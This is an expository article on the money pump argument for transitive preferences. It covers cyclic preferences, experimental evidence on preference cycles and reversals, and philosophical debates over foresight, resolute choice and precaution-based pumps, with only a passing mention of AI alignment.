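# The money pump argument for transitive preferences and its use in AI coherence arguments

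## Cyclic preferences and how they can be made to cost money

A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. The agent typically has cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever item it holds, it will pay to trade for another, and after three trades it has its original item and less money. Philosophers and economists use the money pump to argue that such preferences are irrational. Some of them use further money pumps to argue that a rational agent must conform to all of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Some writers on AI alignment have used this conclusion to predict how advanced AI will behave.

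### Preferences, cycles and expected utility

The basic relation is ranking one option at least as high as another. An agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when it ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A. It is indifferent (A ~ B) when it ranks each at least as high as the other. Any small improvement to one option then creates a strict preference, so someone indifferent between two job offers will take whichever one adds a hundred dollars. An agent has a preferential gap (A ∥ B) when it ranks neither option at least as high as the other, and some small improvements leave that gap in place. For example, someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music usually still cannot after the law firm offers another hundred dollars.

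Preferences are transitive if an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A cycle breaks this rule. From A ≻ B and B ≻ C, transitivity yields that the agent ranks A at least as high as C, and C ≻ A contradicts that. (Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle, and those cases need pumps of their own.)

Expected utility theory deals with gambles. An agent conforms to it if there is some way of assigning a number u(o), a utility, to every final outcome o so that the agent always ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average, Σ p(o)·u(o). An even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 comes to 5, so such an agent prefers a sure outcome worth 6. Johan Gustafsson's book-length defence of the pump, *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), takes the theory, for gambles with finitely many outcomes,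 to follow from four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other, so it has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: the rule just given.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other such gamble is worse than B.

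### Mr. S. and the department head

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, told the story that later versions copy, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. the choice of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Each of Mr. S.'s preferences looks sensible on its own. He prefers A to B because the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is enough to outweigh rank.

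Suppose Mr. S. holds C, the assistant professorship. The department head points out that Mr. S. would rather have B and offers it for a small fee, so Mr. S. pays $25. He then pays another $25 to move from B to A. The department head next points out that Mr. S. prefers C to A and offers to arrange that too. The story ends there, but a third $25 payment would return Mr. S. to C $75 poorer, and nothing in his preferences would stop him from repeating the cycle.

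Davidson and colleagues drew two separate arguments from the case. The first doesn't involve a trader or money. They proposed that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another one. His preferences therefore fail to guide choice, which is what preferences are supposed to do. The second argument is that a trader can exploit his preferences to take his money, and it would hold even if somebody found an acceptable rule for choosing from a cycle.

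*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses one such rule, which forbids an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. In a three-way cycle no option has a rival like that (C beats A, for example, but A beats B and C does not), so the rule permits all three jobs. Anyone who accepts the rule can therefore say that Mr. S. is able to choose rationally. He still loses $75, which is a good reason to base the argument against cyclic preferences on the money pump instead.

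The name "money pump" dates from 1965. In the now-standard form, only the last trade needs to involve a payment or other loss. The agent starts with A, swaps it for C, and swaps C for B. It then swaps B for A−, a *souring* of A, which is an option just like A but worse in one respect the agent cares about, such as having less money. The agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

### What the simple pump assumes

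Mr. S. has to keep the same preferences while he trades. Davidson and colleagues considered a person who prefers x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x at a later time. They answered that x at the earlier time and x at the later one are different options, so there is no cycle. They also thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with particular choices as evidence for it. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C after the first two choices, they would have reconsidered the verdict against him.

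The agent must also be willing to pay for swaps, since one that swaps in circles without paying loses nothing. The usual reply is that a strict preference has some margin, so if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X, perhaps X minus a cent, to Y. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats this as a requirement of rationality in its own right. The assumption is mild but substantive. The payments must also be too small to change the rest of the ranking, as $25 presumably is when salaries differ in steps of $500.

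Finally, Mr. S. treats each offer as if it were the only one he would get. This is myopic choice, and *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that it makes the standard pump unconvincing, because an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance may turn one of them down.

### Whether people have cyclic preferences

Mr. S. overlooks small differences in pay but reacts to a large one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed an experiment around that habit. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less with a probability 1/24 higher, down to gamble e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The cards showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so the small steps in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better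 odds when comparing a with e, which produces a cycle.

Tversky picked 8 of 18 Harvard undergraduates who leaned toward intransitive choices in a first session. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of five options, a to e. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever option in a pair they chose more than half the time. By that measure, six of the eight violated transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, yet chose e over a 85 percent of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences obeyed it.

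Tversky described the money pump as well known, but he doubted that these students were irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives a good approximation, unless the choices are designed to exploit the habit, as they were in his experiment. It is unclear how common the habit is. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of this family.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) raises a more basic doubt about whether the cycles existed at all. It gives the example of an adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the nearer of two venues. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni center (A) and ranks the venues A, B, C. On Wednesdays she is next to the library (B) and ranks them B, C, A. On Fridays she is across from the coffee shop (C) and ranks them C, A, B. Over the term she chooses A over B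 two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Tversky's criterion counts this as a cycle, although she never had cyclic preferences at any one time. A trader could charge her each day for switching to the venue she wants, and by Friday she would have paid three fees and returned to the venue she started with, but she would also have had a convenient meeting each day.

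The test that Regenwetter and colleagues prefer is whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed frequencies. For any three options this requires

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and just passes, while a person who chose in a circle every time would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students departs from the model by more than chance would explain. The same team then ran the experiment on 18 unscreened students, with 20 choices per pair and three sets of gambles, two for cash and one for gift certificates. One student violated the model significantly, in both cash sets. In 107 sets of pooled data, most from published studies, the team found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce.

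These results do not rule out cyclic preferences. A person with a fixed cycle who mistakenly chooses against it one time in three would produce exactly the adviser's frequencies, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases. But the results make it unlikely that many people follow a cycle reliably, as a money pump requires.

### Pumps in the laboratory and the supermarket

Experimenters have still taken money from people by exploiting a different inconsistency, which psychologists call a preference reversal. The "P bet" gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. Many people choose the P bet over the $ bet but name a higher selling price for the $ bet. This looks like a cycle. If a person who chose the P bet prices it at $3 and the $ bet at $5, then for that person the P bet is better than the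 $ bet, which is as good as $5, which is better than $3, which is as good as the P bet.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, turned such answers into trades. According to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, participants chose within six pairs of bets and put a price on every bet, then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenters pumped every reversed pair at the end of each run. With the prices above, they would sell the participant the $ bet for $5, exchange it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $3, so the participant lost $2 of a starting stake of $7. Reversals in this group fell from 2.42 per person in the first run to 1.60 in the second. Without the pump, they fell only from 1.89 to 1.68. Losing money evidently made people reverse their preferences less often, but it didn't eliminate reversals.

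In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) reduced the experiment to little more than a money pump. They presented one pair at a time and repeated the losing trades until the participant's prices agreed with the choice. According to Braga, 29 of 83 people reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Five of them reversed again on the second pair, and none did on the third.

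In both experiments, the rules bound participants to trade at the prices they had stated, so nobody could refuse the last trade after realizing it would leave them worse off. The losses show what inconsistent answers cost when they are binding, but they do not show that people would voluntarily complete a cycle of trades that loses them money.

A reversal need not come from a cycle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in a 1990 experiment that Braga reviews. They fixed a sum of money X for each pair of bets and looked at 620 reversals in which X fell between the person's prices for the two bets. A person with cyclic preferences would choose the $ bet over X and X over the P bet, but only 10 percent of the reversals fit this pattern. In 65.5 percent, the person chose X over both bets, despite having priced the $ bet above X. Naming a price probably draws more attention to the size of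 the prize than choosing does, so the two procedures elicit different rankings, neither of which has to be cyclic.

Plain error accounts for more of the preference reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, modelled people who have a fixed preference between the bets but sometimes choose or price wrongly. The model fitted the data only when experimenters actually played the bets out. Reversals were still common then, at 36 percent of 3,185 observations in earlier studies with real payments.

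Cycles do appear in experiments that involve only choices. In four such experiments, which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden published in 1989 and 1991, 576 people chose between pairs drawn from sets of three options. According to Braga, 13.9 percent of the 1,856 resulting triples of choices were cycles in the direction predicted by regret theory, according to which people compare each outcome with what the other option would have paid. Only 2.9 percent were cycles in the opposite direction, and random mistakes would not obviously favour one direction. But the cycles became rarer when the experimenters changed the layout of the options on the page, which makes it harder to interpret them as lasting preferences.

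Shopping records provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2011 Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a money pump index, the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could have extracted from inconsistent purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example, put here in dollars. A shopper buys basket 1 for $11 when basket 2 costs $8, and another time buys basket 2 for $9 when basket 1 costs $7. Each purchase implies a preference for the more expensive basket, so the two preferences conflict. Ignoring timing, a trader who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to the shopper at its higher price would spend $15 and collect $20. The index is 5/20, or 25 percent.

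Real purchase records contain too many possible cycles to check them all. With 25 observations, there are more than a trillion cycles of length ten, so earlier work mostly stopped at cycles of four. Kader samples from the full range, using the supermarket scanner data from the 2011 study, in which 396 households made inconsistent purchases. The resulting averages are close to those from short cycles. Caradonna, also in 2026, proposes counting only independent cycles, because some contradictions imply others. The pump is hypothetical on all of these measures, since no trader ever approached the households. The index also assumes that a household's tastes stay fixed, so it can count purchases made because of a heat wave or a birthday party as irrational.

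Open money pumping is rare. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, suggest that ordinary people encounter it mainly in confidence tricks, and that they protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by making their preferences consistent. In their experiment, people traded repeatedly in a market without a money pump, and preference reversals did not fade with experience.

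## Whether looking ahead or keeping to a plan prevents the loss

The simplest protection against a money pump is to stop trading. In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick argued that a person with cyclic preferences can notice where the trades are leading and turn down the next one. Schick also denied that the value of several trades together must equal the sum of their separate values. Mr. S. may think each swap is worth $25 on its own and still think all three together are worth nothing.

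The reply matters because a fair test of rationality has to give the agent as much information as the trader. Anyone can lose money to someone who knows more, and *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) points out that such a loss is no reason to doubt the loser's rationality. If Mr. S. knows every offer in advance, whether he still loses money depends on how he chooses.

### Backward induction and the standard pump

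Philosophers and economists distinguish several ways of choosing in a series like this:

- A myopic agent takes each offer on its own, as Mr. S. did in the original story.
- A naive agent picks a plan with an acceptable result and starts on it, without asking whether it will carry the plan out.
- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It predicts its last choice first, then makes each earlier choice in the light of those predictions.
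- A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even where it would choose otherwise without the plan.

The economist Peter Hammond helped to establish these distinctions in the 1970s. In 1988 he proposed the demanding standard that an agent should follow a plan only if it would pick that plan's result in a single choice among the results of all available plans. He also held that later choices should depend only on what still lies ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a similar principle, Decision-Tree Separability, under which only what the agent can still reach affects which choice is rational now. The philosopher Edward McClennen replied in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that agents who violate expected utility theory cannot always meet both demands. Sophisticated agents keep separability and sometimes get worse results. McClennen preferred to give up separability to avoid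 those worse results.

Sophistication, or looking ahead, is enough to prevent the loss in the standard money pump. Suppose Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and holds the full professorship (A). The department head will offer him the assistant professorship (C), then the associate professorship (B), then the full professorship minus a $25 fee (A−). If he refuses any offer, the series ends.

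Mr. S. starts from the last offer. If he held B, he would pay for A−, since he prefers even A− to B. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave him with A−. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse B and keep C. That makes the first offer a choice between A and C, and he takes C. He swaps once, pays nothing and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he had. A naive Mr. S. could still lose. He might plan to stop at B, but once he held B he could no longer keep A for free, and he would pay for A−.

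Rabinowicz shows that backward induction stops pumps of this kind with any number of options and rounds. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts where a first trade will lead, so it trades only if it prefers that result to what it already has. McClennen reached the same conclusion in 1990, and Rabinowicz agreed in 1995 but two years later found a pump that foresight does not stop.

### Offers that come back

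In Rabinowicz's pump, the department head makes Mr. S. an offer in each of three rounds, repeating any offer he refuses in the next round. His final job depends only on how many offers he accepts. Accepting none leaves him with A, one with C, two with B and three with A−, and he prefers each of these results to the one before it.

In the last round he will accept whatever the department head offers, because no more offers follow. Knowing this, he also accepts in the second round, since refusing would mean making one fewer trade and ending up with a job he likes less. In the first round, then, he will end up with A− if he accepts and B if he refuses. He prefers A−, so he accepts. He makes all three trades and pays $25 for the job he began with.

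This reasoning requires Mr. S. to trust his own rationality even after he has acted irrationally. If the rational course is to accept every offer, refusing the first is a mistake, and after making it he may doubt that he will choose well later. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would foolishly refuse the other two and end up with C, but that if he refused it, he would choose sensibly afterwards and get B. He prefers B to C, so he should refuse. Accepting is then irrational, so his expectations are consistent, because he predicts foolish choices only after an irrational one. He refuses and keeps his $25.

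Mr. S. might dismiss a single refusal as a slip. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, answers that two slips in a row would be quite a coincidence, and that even one slip may shake some people's confidence. Dougherty's own pump works without backward induction. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for vanilla plus a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting each offer gets her a flavour she prefers, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she ends up with one pint of each again, but less money.

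The ice cream pump applies to fewer cases. It works only on goods that come in units, and only if Jones's preferences between flavours don't depend on how much of each she has, so it couldn't work with Mr. S.'s jobs. It also assumes that her response to one offer doesn't affect her response to the next.

### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solved the problem of trust by reversing the order of the offers. Mr. S. holds A. The department head first offers A−, which amounts to charging him $25 to keep his job. If he refuses, the head offers B, and if he refuses that too, C. This time, accepting an offer ends the series. Backward induction again starts from the last row of the table:

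| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B, which he would take next | Pays for A− |
| Second | B | C, which he would take next | Takes B |
| Third | C | A | Takes C |

Mr. S. pays $25 straight away for a professorship he could have kept for nothing.

Mr. S. is recommended to accept each offer, and the offers end once he accepts, so the argument never depends on how he would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove by contradiction that refusing the first offer is not rational. Suppose it were rational. Mr. S. would then reach the second offer still rational and still trusting that he will be. If refusing that offer were also rational, he would expect to end up taking C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing is not rational, and he takes B. Since he prefers A− to B, refusing the first offer was not rational either, which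 contradicts the assumption.

The design inverts an earlier one from *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001), in which the agent only misses out on a gain. Mr. S. could swap job A for B, B for C, and C for A plus a small bonus. He foresees that he would stop at B, which he ranks below A, so he refuses the first swap and never gets the bonus.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also lengthen their pump until the first offer costs more than a million dollars. This works only if the agent will pay one cent more for each preferred option no matter how much it has already lost, and few people living on $5,000 a year would have such steady preferences. But the argument against cyclic preferences requires only the small payment.

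Arif Ahmed has defended a rule that would make Mr. S. refuse the first offer. Under this rule, called self-regulation, an agent avoids any option that may lead to a result it would not pick from the results of all available plans. Mr. S. would never pick A− when A is among those results, so he turns the offer down. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to him, because if he is rational he will take B next, and he prefers A− to B. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts that only the options still ahead matter, but a resolute agent does not accept this.

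### Keeping to a plan

A resolute Mr. S. plans to refuse all three offers and keeps A without paying anything. Only the last refusal, of C, goes against his preferences, since he prefers A to A− and B but prefers C to A.

McClennen's case for resolute choice is practical. The sophisticated and the resolute Mr. S. have the same preferences and information, but the sophisticated one ends up with A− and the resolute one with A, and both agree that A is better. McClennen took such losses as a reason to consider resoluteness the better policy. As Rabinowicz explains the theory, a resolute agent does not have to force itself to follow its plan, because adopting the plan changes how it evaluates later options. By the last offer, the resolute Mr. S. therefore judges A to be the better choice.

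The agent needs an acceptable result to aim at, which is a problem if every job is worse than some other job. McClennen assumed that some option is always acceptable. The rule discussed earlier would supply one, because it permits all three jobs in the cycle. It also excludes A−, because A beats both A− and everything that A− beats.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson rejects six versions of resolute choice as replies to the money pump. On the most literal version, Mr. S. refuses C while still preferring it. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because Mr. S.'s preference already accounts for everything he cares about. The plan made sense at the first offer, when it saved him $25, but at the last offer he is choosing between keeping A and taking C, and he prefers C.

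McClennen's defender can answer that this objection assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle in dispute. If a rational agent may judge a plan as a whole, the $25 the plan saved is still a reason to follow it at the final step. But the defender must then accept the awkward consequence that Mr. S. can rationally turn down C at that point, even though he would like the result of taking it better and nobody would penalize him.

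If the plan instead makes Mr. S. prefer A to C, his preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument, since preferences that a person has to give up to escape exploitation still seem irrational. A defender of cyclic preferences can reply that Mr. S. could prefer A to C only during the series and then go back to preferring C to A. He would then have cyclic preferences in everyday choices without ever losing money because of them.

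Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences by planning is an option that the original series does not contain, and that a high enough cost would make it unattractive. Rabinowicz, who does not follow McClennen, rejects a similar complaint because a resolute agent still has to decide at every offer whether to continue, and so still faces the original series. The point about cost is harder to answer, because if changing his preferences cost enough, Mr. S. would do better to pay the $25.

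Finally, Mr. S. may care about the plan itself. At the last offer he would then compare keeping A as planned with taking C and breaking his plan. Schick had similarly suggested that someone who prefers A− to B might still prefer B to A− when he could have kept A for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that a past decision is not in itself a reason to act. By the time Mr. S. could pay for A− in the standard pump, the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. And if agents could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no behaviour would count as inconsistent.

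This shows that there must be some limit on what an agent can rationally care about, but it doesn't show that caring about plans is beyond that limit. Many people value doing what they have decided to do, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken. Gustafsson acknowledges that ruling out such concerns goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The argument against cyclic preferences therefore depends on a substantive claim about what is worth caring about, at least when the agent is resolute in this way.

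Rabinowicz considers resoluteness a useful ability that people have to different degrees, and he thinks rationality does not require it. He recommends counting a plan as available only if one expects to carry it out. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, likewise regards lacking this ability as a misfortune, not a fault.

### Whether being exploited proves irrationality

If Sobel is right, Mr. S. can lose money without doing anything wrong. Rabinowicz illustrates this possibility with a married couple who share their assets but decide separately. The wife ranks y above x and x above z, while her husband ranks z above y. A trader can charge her to swap x for y, then him to swap y for z, then her again to swap z for x. The couple pay to end up where they started, although neither has cyclic preferences and both know what is happening. The comparison is imperfect because the couple disagree with each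 other, while Mr. S. has the same preferences at every offer.

Rabinowicz, *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that a trader can exploit only agents who decide on each offer separately instead of on the whole package. Money pumps therefore show only that anyone who wants the convenience of deciding piecemeal had better have consistent preferences. Rabinowicz still thinks that transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, but that its defenders need to support it in some other way.

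*Money-Pump Arguments* uses two principles to conclude that cyclic preferences are always irrational. An agent is irrational if it knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free, and preferences that force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Under the second principle, it doesn't matter that cynical department heads are rare. Gustafsson grants that paying the $25 is sensible given Mr. S.'s preferences, but holds that the preferences themselves are irrational. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can have good grounds will reject the second principle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left the question open in their joint paper.

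Avoiding exploitation may also require less than transitivity. In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement to take up opportunities, which they call maximal opportunism. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two further conditions to derive choices that fit a single ranking. Their result shows that wanting to avoid being pumped does not lead to transitive preferences without assumptions like backward induction and separability. The 2020 pump makes both of these assumptions, so the result does not refute it.

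The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has raised a different worry, that the argument begs the question. On a common reading, it assumes that it is irrational to make choices that lead to a dispreferred option. But an agent choosing among all the options in a cycle must end up with a dispreferred one, because for each option there is another it prefers. A defender of cyclic preferences would therefore never grant the assumption, and the story about trades would add nothing to the argument.

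Gustafsson's first principle is narrower and largely avoids this charge. A− is worse than A in one respect and better in none, so even a defender of cycles can see something wrong with paying to end up with it. Gustafsson's own reason for the narrower principle involves a trader who keeps offering more money but takes it all back, plus a fee, from anyone who never stops accepting. Wherever people stop, they could have had more, and it would be absurd to call them irrational for wanting money.

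The charge is stronger against an argument Gustafsson published in 2013, which has no trader and, like the first argument of Davidson and colleagues, relies on a single choice among all three jobs. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs need not determine a choice among three. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome. Maurice also prefers mountaineering to home, because staying home would look cowardly if the alternative were a mountain. When offered all three, he can happily choose Rome.

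### Cases for rational cycles

Maurice arguably has no cycle, since staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home for comfort are different outcomes. Other cases are harder to redescribe. Rabinowicz discusses George Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer cannot see small differences in shade but prefers one shade to another when the difference is large enough. The first box can look better than the second in red, the second better than the third in blue, and the third better than the first in green, while the other two colours look the same in each comparison. It seems sensible to choose a box that looks better in one colour and no worse in the others, but doing so here produces a cycle.

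Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that even "better than" may not be transitive. A short period of severe pain seems better than a much longer period of slightly milder pain, and the same seems true at every step down to mild discomfort. Yet years of torture seem far worse than a very long life with some extra mosquito bites. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations can matter when comparing different pairs of options. If he is right, some people with cyclic preferences are judging correctly.

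The best-known case is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from 1990. A man wears a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. At 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

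The 2020 pump works on cycles of any length, including this man's. Suppose he is in agony at 1,000 with his $10 million, and a trader who can turn the dial back offers to let him pay a little to stay there. If he refuses, the trader will offer him setting 999 with its smaller fortune, then 998, and so on down to 0, and the first offer he accepts will be the last. He would accept 0 at the end because he prefers it to 1,000. He would accept 1 just before that because he prefers it to 0, and by backward induction he would accept 999 as soon as it was offered. He therefore expects to end up at 999 if he refuses to pay, and since he prefers 1,000 even after the small payment, he pays to stay there.

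That is a good reason to doubt that the man should follow his preferences one step at a time, and Quinn did not think he should. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though one more step would always look better when the man got there. This is resolute choice, so Quinn's defence faces the same objections as McClennen's.

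## From ruling out cycles to expected utility and probability

The money pump in which Mr. S. pays to keep his job works only because his preferences form a strict cycle. Transitivity rules out more than strict cycles, and it is only one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to give money-pump arguments for all four.

### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

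Suppose a man takes sugar in his coffee only for the taste. He cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but he can tell three from one and prefers three. Call three lumps A, one lump B and two lumps C. Then A ≻ B, B ~ C and C ~ A. These preferences violate transitivity, since he ranks B at least as high as C and C at least as high as A, but not B at least as high as A. The pump that worked on Mr. S. fails here because, if he refuses every offer up to the last, he can choose between A and C, and he prefers either one to paying for A.

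Gustafsson's solution is to offer him gambles. A wheel lands on red, blue or green, and the colour determines how much sugar he gets:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

On red, G1 gives the man A and G2 gives him B, and he prefers A. On blue, G1 gives him B instead of C, and on green, C instead of A, and he ranks each of these at least as high as the alternative. So G1 is never worse than G2 and sometimes better, and he should prefer it. By the same reasoning, he should prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. He now has a strict cycle of preferences over the gambles, so the trader can pump him as before. The method works whenever A ≻ B, B is at least as good as C, and C is at least as good as A.

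In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) objected to an earlier version of this reasoning. He imagines a climber who is indifferent between Mont Blanc and Monte Rosa, and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, but prefers Mont Blanc to the much lower Gran Paradiso. The gambles depend on how fit the climber will be next year. In excellent shape he would find all three climbs equally dull, and in mediocre shape equally horrendous, so he cares which one he gets only if his fitness is fair. Two of the three comparisons between gambles are then ties, so there is no strict cycle. Mongin argues that a roulette wheel does not solve the problem, because the climber's fitness remains uncertain whatever the wheel does. There may also be no strict cycle if the agent thinks one of the three events is impossible.

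Mongin's objection limits the argument to agents who rank the outcomes the same way in all three events and think each event possible. The argument applies to the coffee drinker, as long as he trusts the wheel. It might also apply to the climber if "Mont Blanc in excellent shape" and "Mont Blanc in fair shape" count as different outcomes. Gustafsson defines an outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about, which would support treating them as different.

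The argument for transitivity still has a gap, because the gambles don't rule out an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but has no ranking between A and C. Gustafsson relies on completeness to exclude this case, so completeness needs a separate money pump argument.

### A pump for preferential gaps

Suppose a graduate cannot rank a job in law (A) against a job in music (B), and still could not if either paid $100 less. She has the law job, and a trader offers to swap it for the music job, then to swap back for $100. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with the law job and $100 less (A−), when she could have kept both the job and the money.

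But the pump is non-forcing, meaning that she need not make both trades. At the second offer she may just as well keep the music job, and then the trader has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson grants that the pump is a poor way to take anyone's money.

He still thinks that the graduate would be making a mistake in the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, and he holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. The second swap is not irrational, because the law job at full pay is gone by then and she does not prefer music to A−. So the first swap must be. He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the music job.

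This gives Gustafsson a precautionary premise: it is irrational to choose an option that may lead to a worse result than the alternative and cannot lead to a better one. A graduate who takes this precaution keeps her law job and escapes the simple pump. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump then exploits the precaution itself. The trader offers her, in turn, A−, the law job minus $200 (A−−), the music job (B) and the music job minus $100 (B−). Accepting any offer ends the series. She has a gap between every version of the law job and every version of the music job. Backward induction starts with the fourth offer:

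| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B− | A | Either |
| Third | B | A or B− | Takes B, since B− is worse and she does not prefer A |
| Second | A−− | B | Either |
| First | A− | A−− or B | Pays for A−, since A−− is worse and she does not prefer B |

She pays $100 at once, and this time her preferences and the precaution together require it.

The pump assumes that she still could not compare the two careers if either were made slightly worse, which seems reasonable if she is really at a loss to compare them. It is more doubtful that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an example from Rabinowicz in which an agent is torn between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Each swap in the simple pump is an improvement according to one ranking, but the agent ends up with A−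 instead of A, which is worse according to both. Gustafsson answers that if only the series as a whole were irrational, nothing would steer the agent away from it at any particular moment.

### Thornley's policy

The graduate may also know in advance how she will settle ties. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that agents like her never choose an option they rank below one they have already turned down. In the simple pump, she may swap law (A) for music, but she will then refuse A− because she ranks it below A.

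The policy also stops the Precaution Money Pump. If she has refused B, she will not take B−, so refusing the third offer would leave her with A. If she has refused A−, she will not take A−−. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, so she has no reason to pay.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows all the offers in advance and that it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It moves on only if it does not rank both Y and Z below X. If it ranks Y below X, the policy forbids Y and leaves it with Z. But if it preferred Y to Z, by transitivity it would also rank Z below X, and it would not have moved on. So the policy never makes it take Z when it prefers Y. Thornley says the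 proof extends easily to longer series of choices.

The assumption of transitivity matters because an agent with X ≻ Y ≻ Z but a preferential gap between X and Z could turn down X, find that the policy forbids Y, and have to take Z even though it prefers Y.

Before Thornley, Gustafsson considered a similar approach, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He objects that a lost option is a sunk cost. Suppose the graduate has refused B and must now choose between A and B−. The policy excludes B− because it is worse than B, but she can no longer have B. She has no preference between the two jobs she can still get, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

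This shows at most that rationality does not require the policy. Following it could still be rational, since keeping A does not go against her preferences either. A graduate who has the policy, and knows that she has it, can refuse the first offer and lose nothing. Gustafsson intends his argument for precaution to cover her too, because it makes no assumption about what she expects to do. But then it implies that she is irrational to swap law for music even when she is certain that she will keep the music job, which is hard to accept. Her position is also easier to defend than a resolute Mr. S.'s, since he has to turn down a job he prefers.

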